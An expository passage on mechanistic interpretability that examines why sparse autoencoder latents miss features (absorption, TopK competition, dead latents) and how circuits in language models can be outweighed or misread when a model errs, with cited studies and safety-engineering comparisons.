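This arrangement adds no reconstruction error because "short" never occurs without its S. If v sometimes appeared alone, the SAE would have to subtract u from the merged direction, and a latent cannot be negative. Chanin and colleagues checked this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When all four occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent went silent whenever the second feature was present, while the latents for the other two features stayed correct. Another set of experiments, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*,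 shows that this can happen even when the second feature sometimes occurs without the first, if the sparsity penalty is strong enough. When the features' relative strengths vary, the general latent sometimes weakens instead of going silent.

The same thing happens in real models. Latent 6,510 in a public SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is silent on "short". Latent 1,085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its decoder direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of the property.

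Chanin and colleagues then prompted the model for the word's first letter and ablated the latents. Latent 1,085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. So the model represented that "short" starts with S and used that information, but an analyst watching latent 6,510 would have concluded that it did not.

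To measure how common this is, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations for each letter and identified the SAE's main latents for that letter. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent affected the spelling much more than the rest did and its direction pointed at least slightly towards the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

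The measure probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out words for which several latents share the absorbed property or the main latent is only weakened. It also fails beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has moved the first-letter information to a later token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) describes a newer version that avoids this problem by calculating how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction instead of ablating the latent. Even with the stricter, ablation-based measure, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents.

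Whether the general latent has failed depends on what determines its function. If its label does, the latent fails systematically, every time "short" appears. But if its function is whatever training selected it for, staying silent on "short" is part of that function, because the silence lowered the loss. The label is the relevant standard for an analyst who wants to find every case of a property. A latent for deception could be silent on exactly the kinds of deception that have their own latents, and the analyst would have to find all of those latents to catch the cases it misses.

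### Competition for a limited number of places

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty. Instead, it gives every latent a score, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three latents score 5.0, 2.1 and 2.0 on a sentence. A paraphrase changes the last two scores to 2.0 and 2.1. The second latent goes silent although its score has hardly changed, because whether it is active also depends on the other latents' scores.

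In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the sensitivity of latents in TopK SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, checked the paraphrases by hand, and defined sensitivity as how often a latent that was active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. When they enlarged the SAE from 3,072 latents, with 32 allowed to be active at once, to 12,288 latents, with 128 allowed, the sensitivity of rare latents (active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations) fell from 0.650 to 0.585. The sensitivity of common latents (active on at least half of activations) fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956.

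They then varied the number of latents and the number of places separately. The number of latents made little difference, with average sensitivities between 0.570 and 0.589. The number of places mattered much more:

| Places, k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a near tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

In a near tie, the last latent selected and the first one excluded differ by less than 0.01. Latents become less reliable as k increases because the lower ranks are more crowded, so a small change in wording can reorder more latents there. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% went silent on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. Reconstruction improved over the same range of k, so the usual score would have favoured the least stable SAEs.

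Some of these losses occur without competition. The ReLU still applies after the selection, and with a large k the kth-highest score is often negative. Every latent with a positive score is then selected, so it can go silent only if its own score falls to zero or below. The sensitivity figures include both kinds of loss. Huang and colleagues also examined an SAE for Gemma-2-9B in which each latent has its own threshold and does not compete for selection. On the paraphrase, 62% of the activations nearest the threshold disappeared, compared with 1.5% of those farthest from it. A latent is unreliable when its score is close to any cutoff, and a larger k may lower the average sensitivity partly by admitting weaker activations.

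The dropout rates are not failure rates either. A latent for the word "transcends" should be inactive when a paraphrase uses "surpasses" instead. The SAEs were also trained on single-token activations, but the test used each text's average activation over all its tokens, which may behave differently.

Huang and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a loss term that penalises the SAE when a latent that is active on a text does not clearly outrank its close competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 and hardly affected the reconstruction. It helped less in a Qwen model and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. In GPT-2, the share of rare latents that stayed active on the right paraphrase rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, by 5.5 points. Most of the improvement may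 therefore come from latents being active more often in general, which would reduce missing activations but add spurious ones.

When a latent goes silent on a paraphrase, the model may not have missed anything, since its activation can carry the same meaning while the SAE selects different latents. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the latents that drop out correspond to concepts that are actually lost. Training a probe on the original inputs and testing it on the paraphrases would help answer this.

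### Latents that never activate

Some latents, which researchers call dead, are silent on every input. If a latent's input to the ReLU is negative on every activation, its output is always zero and small changes to its weights have no effect, so training has no signal to revive it. In the SAEs for Pythia-70m, which had 2,048 latents per layer, the number of dead latents ranged from 6 in the last layer to 422 in the third. Huang and colleagues found that 76.4% of the latents in an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-9B were ever active, but only 51.5% in one with 65,536.

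One common remedy is an additional loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the others leave out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this loss in their synthetic benchmark, but many latents still died in some SAEs when few could be active at a time. These latents did still activate on rare occasions.

The length of the test matters. If a latent is silent on a million independently drawn tokens, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence only that it activates on fewer than three tokens in a million. A latent for a very rare disease could stay silent throughout this test and still work correctly.

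A truly dead latent has no activating examples, so nobody can label it or say which inputs it should have caught. It therefore can't be said to have missed any, and its recall is undefined. The SAE as a whole may still be worse, because a feature this latent could have represented may have no latent, or may share one with something else. The dead latent has no effect on the model itself.

### How often do clear latents miss similar texts?

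A latent that looks easy to interpret can still be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without labels, because when a latent is silent on texts written from a label, either the latent or the label may be at fault. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen passages that activated the latent, with the activating words marked, and asked for new passages of the same kind. They defined sensitivity as the share of ten new passages that activated the latent. When they added labels to the instructions in early trials, the new passages activated the latents less often, apparently because the labels were too general.

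Their main test used an SAE with about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 latents and kept 2,061. The others either had too few examples in two million tokens of text or did not reliably activate once the passages were cut to about twenty tokens. Of the latents they kept, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, which measures how well a language model can use a description of the latent to predict where it is active. Most of these were also sensitive, but 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

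GPT-4.1-mini may have written unsuitable passages. To check, the researchers showed human judges several real examples for a latent and one other passage, without revealing where that passage came from. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their latent, the judges rated 79% indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. They rated only one of the 62 unrelated to the examples. Eight of the interpretable latents had a sensitivity of zero, but for three of them this may be an artefact, because the generated passages often began with the activating word, which left the model no earlier context.

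This is good evidence that the latents miss texts people would expect them to catch. But a latent may respond to a regularity that the judges did not notice, in which case its silence could be correct. The test also doesn't show why a latent stays silent. Some may be silent because a more specific latent fires instead. This is called absorption, and Tian and colleagues describe it as a special case of low sensitivity. They also did not check whether the model's own activations still encoded the property.

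Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The trend was the same in seven types of SAE, including one designed to avoid the problems of large SAEs. These averages cover only latents that passed the filter, which removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. That difference could distort the comparison, but the trend held when the researchers changed how strict the filter was.

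These results partly contradict those of Huang and colleagues' TopK study. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with width and rises when more latents are active at once, whereas the TopK study found almost no effect of width and a large fall with more active latents. Several differences between the studies could explain this. One used new texts of the same kind and the other used paraphrases, and one recorded activations at single tokens while the other averaged them over a text. The latents also differed greatly in how often they are active. In the main test of Tian and colleagues, about a hundred latents out of a million are active at a time, so the average latent is active on roughly one token in ten thousand, far less often than the latents that Huang and colleagues call rare. Until someone runs both tests on the same SAEs, it is not safe to assume that either a narrower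 SAE or a smaller k will reduce missing activations.

### Recall when the true features are known

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a synthetic benchmark in which many of the known features form hierarchies, such as "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal", which make absorption more likely. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, matched each latent to the known feature closest to it in direction, and counted how often the two were active together.

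Letting more latents be active at once raised recall but lowered precision. The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974, with a recall of 0.968. The probes had the advantage of training on the correct answers, which SAEs are not given. But their success shows that the activations contained nearly all the information about the 4,096 most common features, so missing information cannot explain most of the gap.

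Chanin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested how well SAEs on Gemma-2-2B detect a token's first letter. SAEs with few active latents had high precision and low recall, those with many had low precision and high recall, and none matched the probes. *Sparse but Wrong* concludes that most SAEs in common use allow too few active latents. If so, missing activations are probably a bigger problem in these SAEs than spurious ones.

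The benchmark is limited because the researchers built its features as straight directions, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap. The researchers also deliberately made the SAEs narrower than the set of features, so most features could not have a latent of their own. The benchmark is therefore better for showing that an SAE can miss a feature that is present than for estimating how often this happens in a language model.

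### When the model misses it too

All four mechanisms can occur when the model has missed nothing. But the model can also miss a feature, and an SAE alone can't show which has happened. The clearest case is the tiny network that stores two features in one number, where they cancel out if both are present. Neither a probe nor a later layer can recover them from that number alone. The activation is missing in the model itself, so a better SAE would not help.

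The absorption measure excludes such cases by design, because it only includes words that the probe classifies correctly. An analyst looking for the model's own misses would start with the words on which the probe also fails. Some of these failures will reflect the limits of a linear probe, so the next step is to prompt the model for the first letter. If its output is correct, the information exists somewhere, perhaps at another token or in a form that the probe cannot detect. For example, a latent for "starts with S" in layer 20 could be silent on the word because attention has already copied the letter elsewhere. If the output is wrong, the model may have missed the property, or it may have represented the letter correctly and lost it in later computation.

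The two kinds of silence can also occur together. Suppose the model's feature for French has a strength of 5 on ordinary French but only 0.8 on French in capitals, where the model predicts the next word badly. With λ = 1, the SAE's latent for French is zero on the capitals. The model has partly missed the property, and shrinkage has reduced a weak activation to zero. A company that sorts messages with this latent could replace it with a probe that has a lower threshold and catch most of the French in capitals, but the model's predictions on those messages would be as bad as before.

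## When the answer is wrong, has the circuit failed or been outweighed?

A feature can be active exactly when it should be while the model still gives a wrong answer. This can happen through wrong downstream use, where later components outweigh the activation, compute the wrong result from it or don't use it at all.

Suppose a model is continuing a French sentence in a mostly English document and has to choose between "et" and "and". Its feature for French is active with a strength of 5. The score for "et" minus the score for "and" is roughly a sum of contributions from different parts of the model. The feature's contribution is its strength times the effect that later components give to each unit of it. In these invented numbers, a positive total means "et":

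| Case | Effect per unit | Feature's contribution | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used correctly | 0.8 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Ignored | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Outweighed | 0.8 | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Read for the wrong purpose | −0.4 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

In the last row, later components treat French text as something to translate, so the feature raises the scores of English words. All three errors produce the same wrong word, so a researcher has to measure the contributions to tell them apart. Adding up the contributions is also a simplification, because a later component may respond to one feature only when another is present.

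### Unreliable components that outweigh reliable ones

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found outweighing in the seemingly trivial task of closing the parentheses in a line of code such as `print(str(str(245`. The seven models they tested, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, all have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the correct next token here is the one for three. The models closed one or two parentheses almost perfectly, but many failed on three or four. The last column gives the accuracy after the researchers strengthened up to 60 attention heads.

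| Model | Three, before | Four, before | Four, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | Little change |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | About 100% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | About 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | About 100% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | About 100% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | About 100% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | About 100% |

To choose the heads, they multiplied each component's output by the matrix the model uses to compute its final scores, which gives the amount that component adds to each token's score. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it gave the right token at least as high a score as each of the other three. They called a component a sound mechanism if it was correct on at least 70% of the prompts for each of two or more numbers of parentheses.

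They also calculated precision and recall, counting a component as promoting a token if the token's score is at least half the highest score the component gives to any token. A few components had high recall, but none had high precision. One neuron in CodeLlama shows why. It has a fixed list of token scores, which it multiplies by a positive or negative number depending on the input. A negative number raises the score of the token for one parenthesis, and a positive number raises the scores of the tokens for three and four together, so the neuron cannot promote four without also promoting three.

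CodeLlama also has a head in layer 30 that was right on nearly every prompt of all four kinds, while the full model averaged 96%. So the model sometimes gave a wrong answer even when this head was right.

The researchers ranked the components by how many of the four kinds they handled, and then by F1 score. They multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2, using the same heads for every prompt and at every token. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying five heads raised accuracy on three parentheses from 0% to 100%. Amplifying twenty heads did little harm to general programming ability. On a standard test, CodeLlama fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, Pythia rose from 10.4% to 11.0%, and Llama2 rose from 11.6% to 17.1%.

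Strengthening the reliable components by a factor of two at most was enough, so the right signal must have been present but too weak. The experiment shows less clearly what outweighed it, because the researchers did not remove unreliable components. The training and test prompts came from the same templates and differed only in the number inside the parentheses, so the heads may be less reliable on real code.

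GPT-2 Medium does not fit this explanation well. By the researchers' definition, it has no sound mechanism for four parentheses, only one specialised head that gets them right, yet strengthening heads repaired it. GPT-2 Small also has one such head, and its top heads have similar F1 scores, but the same treatment failed. Rai and colleagues could not explain the difference. On arithmetic, the gains were smaller and less regular. Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL's accuracy on addition stayed at 0%, because a model that cannot add has no reliable component to strengthen.

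### A recognised name and an unknown answer

A signal that should be irrelevant can also outweigh the others. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more interpretable copy of the model's MLPs from 30 million learned features and traced how these features affect each other on individual prompts. They then tested the results by intervening on the original model.

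When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default on any question to the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball". Strengthening the known-answer features on the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport.

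The researchers then asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and were suppressing the refusal. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had also declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study.

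If this account is right, the model correctly recognised Karpathy's name and then took recognition as evidence that it knew one of his papers. One step further along the same path, a feature for "known answer" was active although the model did not know the answer, which is a spurious activation. The same error can therefore be classed as the misuse of a correct activation or as a spurious activation, depending on which feature the engineer is examining. Lindsey and colleagues group features for known people and known answers together, so their account does not show at which step the model began to treat recognition as knowledge.

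The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations, and some did not work. On the question about Jordan, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to cause a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Does the model use what it recognises?

Adding a large multiple of a feature's direction to a model's activations can change an answer even if the feature normally has little effect. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on two latents from earlier research on Gemma 2 2B, one that tends to be active on known entities and one that tends to be active on unknown entities. Adding the second latent's direction at about twice the length of the whole activation raised the share of questions about unknown entities that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.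 When they instead set the latent near the top of its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

They then paired questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones and exchanged the feature's natural values. Let Y(c, z) be how often the model declines on question c when the feature has the value z. Question c₀ is about a known entity, on which the feature's natural value is Z₀, and c₁ and Z₁ are the same for an unknown entity. The natural difference is

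D = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

and the two tests, averaged over the pairs, are

installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / D

removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / D

Installation measures how much of the difference the feature can produce by itself, and removal measures how much disappears without the feature's usual value. Che and Li also tested "known–unknown" directions, which run between the average activations on known and unknown entities. In another test, they used a set of 147 features for matching a verb to its subject, with Y as a difference in scores.

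| What they exchanged | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Subject–verb features | Pythia-70m | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The two latents come closest to the ignored case. They track whether the model has information about an entity, but their natural values have little effect on whether it declines to answer. None of their four results differs reliably from zero, though with 148 pairs, the test could have missed a modest effect.

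Installing the Llama direction's value reproduces 89% of the difference, so later components clearly respond to it. The direction would look ignored to someone who only removed it, but other signals more likely carry the same information and are enough when this one is missing. Che and Li mention compensation by later components as a possibility.

Another test compared questions that used a common name with questions that used a rare name for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this difference, but copying only the known-entity latent recovered none of it. The model therefore uses something at that position other than this latent.

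These results do not refute the account of the Karpathy error, because Che and Li studied a different model and tested single latents, while the account concerns groups of features. The results do show why strong interventions are not enough to prove the account. A better test would be to swap the values that the known-answer features naturally take on questions about Karpathy and Batson.

### Weak signals or bad weights?

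Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten models from five families choose between answering and declining. Their unanswerable questions either had no definite answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or required multiple steps and were missing a supporting document. They also used answerable questions from the same datasets. They measured the highest score of any token that begins an answer, minus the highest score of any token that begins a phrase like "I don't know". This margin is approximately a sum of contributions from heads and MLPs. It was positive, meaning the model preferred to answer, on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

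The margin was usually lower on unanswerable questions, so the models carry information about answerability. The researchers picked out a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, and divided them into those that promote answering, which tend to be in earlier layers, and those that promote declining, which tend to be in later ones. They attribute wrong answers to the correction coming too late and being too weak.

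Their interventions only partly support this. Strengthening the second group up to threefold reduced wrongly given answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrong refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing this group hardly affected how well the margin separated the two kinds of question, whereas removing the first group made the separation much worse and, surprisingly, made the models answer more often. The selection method helps explain this, because a component is placed in the second group, roughly, if it pushes towards declining more strongly on *answerable* questions. These components therefore look more like a general tendency to decline than a correct warning that the others outweigh.

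Better evidence of outweighing comes from a small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues then trained on the separate contributions. It made the right choice 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margin, and cut wrong refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. A simpler classifier, which only gives each contribution and a few summary statistics a fixed weight, achieved most of the gain in accuracy. So on average the models had useful information and combined it badly, though on some of the questions they got wrong they may have had no useful signal at all. The researchers trained the classifiers with the correct answers, but the first classifier also improved on the models' choices on two new datasets.

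### Circuits that reproduce success and miss errors

If a known circuit does its job and loses to the rest of the model, then the circuit alone should get the answer right where the full model gets it wrong. The 26-head circuit that chooses between two names in GPT-2 small does this on most of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues tested whether other circuits do the same, using two measures:

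agreement on right answers = P(circuit and model choose the same answer | model is right)

agreement on wrong answers = P(circuit and model choose the same answer | model is wrong)

When there are more than two options, the circuit has to choose the same wrong answer as the model. They compared the published circuit with three that automated methods had found. ACDC removes connections one by one if the output hardly changes, EAP-IG ranks connections by their estimated effect, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three try to match the model's whole output, including its errors. Here are the results for choosing names with mean ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages:

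| Circuit | Size | Agreement on right answers | Agreement on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

When the model chooses the wrong one of two names, random guessing would match its answer half the time. All four circuits match it less often because they usually still choose the right name. The usual test of a circuit barely detects this difference, since the model is wrong on only 884 of 100,000 prompts.

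The rarity of errors explains only part of why circuits match a model's wrong answers less often than its right ones. On a set of difficult science questions, errors made up 38% of the examples that researchers used to find a circuit in Gemma 2 2B. A circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the right answers but only 54.4% of the wrong ones. In a separate test with ACDC on the names task, giving errors half of the total weight during the search raised agreement on wrong answers from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

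A second possible reason is that errors are often near ties. If the model prefers the wrong name by a tiny margin, almost any disturbance will flip its choice. The researchers therefore paired each error with a right answer that the model preferred by nearly the same margin, and recalculated the gap between the two kinds of agreement. The table covers the names task and a task in which a small model predicts the next argument in a Python function's documentation. "Resampling" replaces activations in the rest of the model with those from another prompt, and "learned constants" are fixed values trained to disturb the output as little as possible.

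| Task and circuit | Replacement | Right | Wrong | Gap (points) | Gap with matched margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, published | Average | 99.5% | 15.2% | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| Names, EAP-IG | Average | 99.1% | 41.7% | 57.4 | 39.5 |
| Names, EAP-IG | Resampling | 97.8% | 51.4% | 46.4 | 21.6 |
| Python, published | Average | 77.1% | 35.8% | 41.3 | 37.1 |
| Python, published | Resampling | 47.2% | 38.9% | 8.2 | 4.4 |
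| Python, EAP-IG | Average | 65.6% | 69.4% | −3.8 | −12.6 |
| Python, EAP-IG | Resampling | 66.3% | 66.3% | 0.0 | −9.0 |
| Python, EAP-IG | Learned constants | 89.9% | 60.0% | 29.9 | 25.9 |

Near ties explain little of the gap for the published names circuit and about half of it for EAP-IG with resampling. On the science questions, they sometimes explain all of it. For example, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B matched 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of errors, but it matched only 46.7% of the right answers whose margins were similar to those of the errors.

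A small gap is not always a good sign, since the published Python circuit has a small gap under resampling mainly because it no longer matches most of the model's right answers. The EAP-IG circuit for the same task is more encouraging because it reproduces about two thirds of the model's right answers and about two thirds of its wrong ones. But the gap returns when the replacement values are learned constants, so the result depends on both the circuit and the type of replacement.

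### What the missing heads were doing

To find out what the published circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to restore, each at a particular position in the sentence, and added 63. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on wrong answers and fell only from 99.3% to 98.9% on right ones. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its right answers.

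Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3%. Shifting the circuit's scores towards the repeated name until it lost as many right answers reached 20.4%. The non-random additions therefore do more than make the circuit worse at the task.

One of the prompts is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", but the model prefers "Courtney". In the published account, the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name. The restored heads bring in information from elsewhere in the sentence, which changes the S-Inhibition Heads' signal. Copying only this changed signal into the original circuit made the circuit give the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

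Part of the information comes from the object. The researchers kept the prompt but gave the restored heads the content they would have read if the object had been a snack. The circuit then chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this while holding the S-Inhibition Heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. It is still unknown which property of a bone matters. The object also mattered in the audit with "the keys", but that audit counted failures differently, so the cause may differ.

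Five restored heads in the first layer also change how the model represents the right name. The Name Mover Heads then retrieve that name less, and the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower a name's score, retrieve it more. Copying this change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These traces show that the circuit was not outvoted in most of the 137 errors. Inside the full model, its own Name Mover Heads copied "Courtney" instead of "Sara" because the signal reaching them had changed. Mean ablation removes the source of that change by replacing the heads that carry information about the object with averages over prompts with many different objects. The isolated circuit therefore gets "Sara" right, but this doesn't show that it did so in the full model.

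In the parentheses errors, the circuit is closer to being outweighed than to failing, since CodeLlama's best head favours the right token even within the full model. To distinguish the two, an engineer should therefore record what the circuit's parts do during the error as well as in isolation. The search for the 63 additions also aimed to reproduce errors, and 56 of the 225 remain unreproduced. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing an error as necessary but not sufficient for explaining it.

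### Accidents in which every component works

Safety engineers have long known that accidents can happen without a broken part. Leveson, in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, calls these system accidents, as distinct from accidents caused by component failure. On one aircraft type, the stall warning could come late if stall conditions arose while the flaps were moving. Every component met its specification, but the way they interacted caused the delay. Leveson argues that failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works best for random, wear-out failures and for accidents that arise within single components.

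The Karpathy error resembles the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe in a handbook on hazard analysis. Sensors on the lander's legs were supposed to report touchdown so that the software could shut down the engines, but they also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements did not include it. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name probably accompanies a known answer often enough to be a useful sign. For Karpathy's papers it was misleading, and it turned off the refusal when the model didn't know the answer.

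The comparison also holds for how people analyse such systems. Leveson and Thomas note that studying components separately and then combining the results assumes, among other things, that a component acts the same alone as it does within the whole. The names circuit violates this assumption, because the heads that choose "Sara" in isolation help to choose "Courtney" in the full model.

Investigators could establish that no component of the aircraft failed because they could compare each part with requirements written before the accident. Nobody wrote requirements for the components of a language model, so whether one failed depends on the requirement a researcher supplies afterwards. If the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are supposed to copy whichever name the earlier signal favours, they worked correctly on the sentence about the bone. If they are supposed to copy the recipient's name,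 they failed.

The cause also differs. Leveson traces almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements, which may demand something unsafe, omit something necessary or leave room for unintended behaviour. A trained model has no list of component requirements to check for an omission. The nearest equivalents are the training data and the loss, and a failure can rarely be traced to one missing line in them. Engineers could add a rule about leg noise to the lander's software, but developers who add questions about famous people's obscure work to a model's training must then test whether the model has learned the rule or only memorised the examples.

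The model as a whole can still have requirements, because its users need things from it. If it credits Karpathy with a paper he did not write, it fails any reasonable requirement, whatever one decides about the features. An engineer can also write a requirement for an interaction, for instance that recognising a name must not suppress a refusal unless the model can produce the fact requested. Researchers could test this on many well-known people by asking for both facts that the model has reliably given before and facts that it has not. If recognition suppresses the refusal equally in both cases, the interaction violates the requirement, even if each feature matches its label perfectly.

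## Has the model failed, or only the sparse autoencoder's account of it?

The SAE is not normally part of the system that answers users. Researchers train it separately on copies of the model's activations. A strange latent that is active when the model gives a wrong answer may therefore have nothing to do with that answer.

The problem can lie in the model's computation, in the latent, in the latent's label, or in the residual, e = x − x̂, which is the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. The residual is easy to forget because no latent represents it, but the model's later layers take the whole activation as input, including the residual.

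Take again the model that has to choose between "et" and "and" in a French sentence, and suppose that later layers score the choice by a fixed weighted sum of the activation. The score then splits into contributions from the latents and one from the residual. In these invented numbers, a positive total means "et", the right answer:

| Case | French latent | Other latents | Residual | Total | Answer |
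|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent silent, model right | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 | "et" |
| Latents normal, model wrong | 4 | −2 | −3 | −1 | "and" |

In the first row, an analyst who looked only at the French latent would report that the model had failed to detect the French. In the second row, every latent has the value it should have on a French sentence. The latents add up to 2, so the analyst would expect "et", but something the SAE left out changes the model's answer to "and".

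Real models also sometimes give the right answer while the relevant latent is silent. Gemma-2-2B correctly identifies S as the first letter of "short" while the main latent for S is silent, although in that case the letter is carried by another latent rather than by the residual. A model can also go wrong in a later layer, even if everything at the SAE's layer was correct.

### What the residual contains

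Researchers usually report how much an SAE captures as the share of variance explained:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation and E is an average over inputs. Shi and colleagues report that the SAEs Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was in the residual.

A component's share of the variance is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and others split the activation for a concept into a small component, chosen for its effect on the output, and a remainder. The small component accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component put that other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. In another study, the direction with the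 most variance had no effect on the output after the first token, yet an SAE had used 593 latents for it.

The residual is also largely systematic. Engels and others, whose results the same survey reports, predicted it from the activation with a simple linear map. The fit (R², where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across SAEs, and a similar map predicted the residual's squared length with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. These omissions can matter, since the circuits that Marks and others built out of latents stopped working properly when they deleted the SAE residuals in the residual stream.

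### Good scores from partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means an SAE has found the right features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and combined about 20 of them to make each artificial activation. Their SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

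When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of which were among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, one of the other three, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features and still explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE can reconstruct an activation without finding the features that produced it because, with 32 directions for every dimension, many different sets of 20 directions add up to nearly the same activation.

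An SAE with the correct features can even reconstruct worse than one with incorrect features, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this in a toy model where about 11 features are active at a time. It compares two SAEs, each limited to 5 active latents. The first, built by hand from the true features, had a mean squared error of 4.88. The second was trained, and its error was only 2.73 even though its latents mixed the features together.

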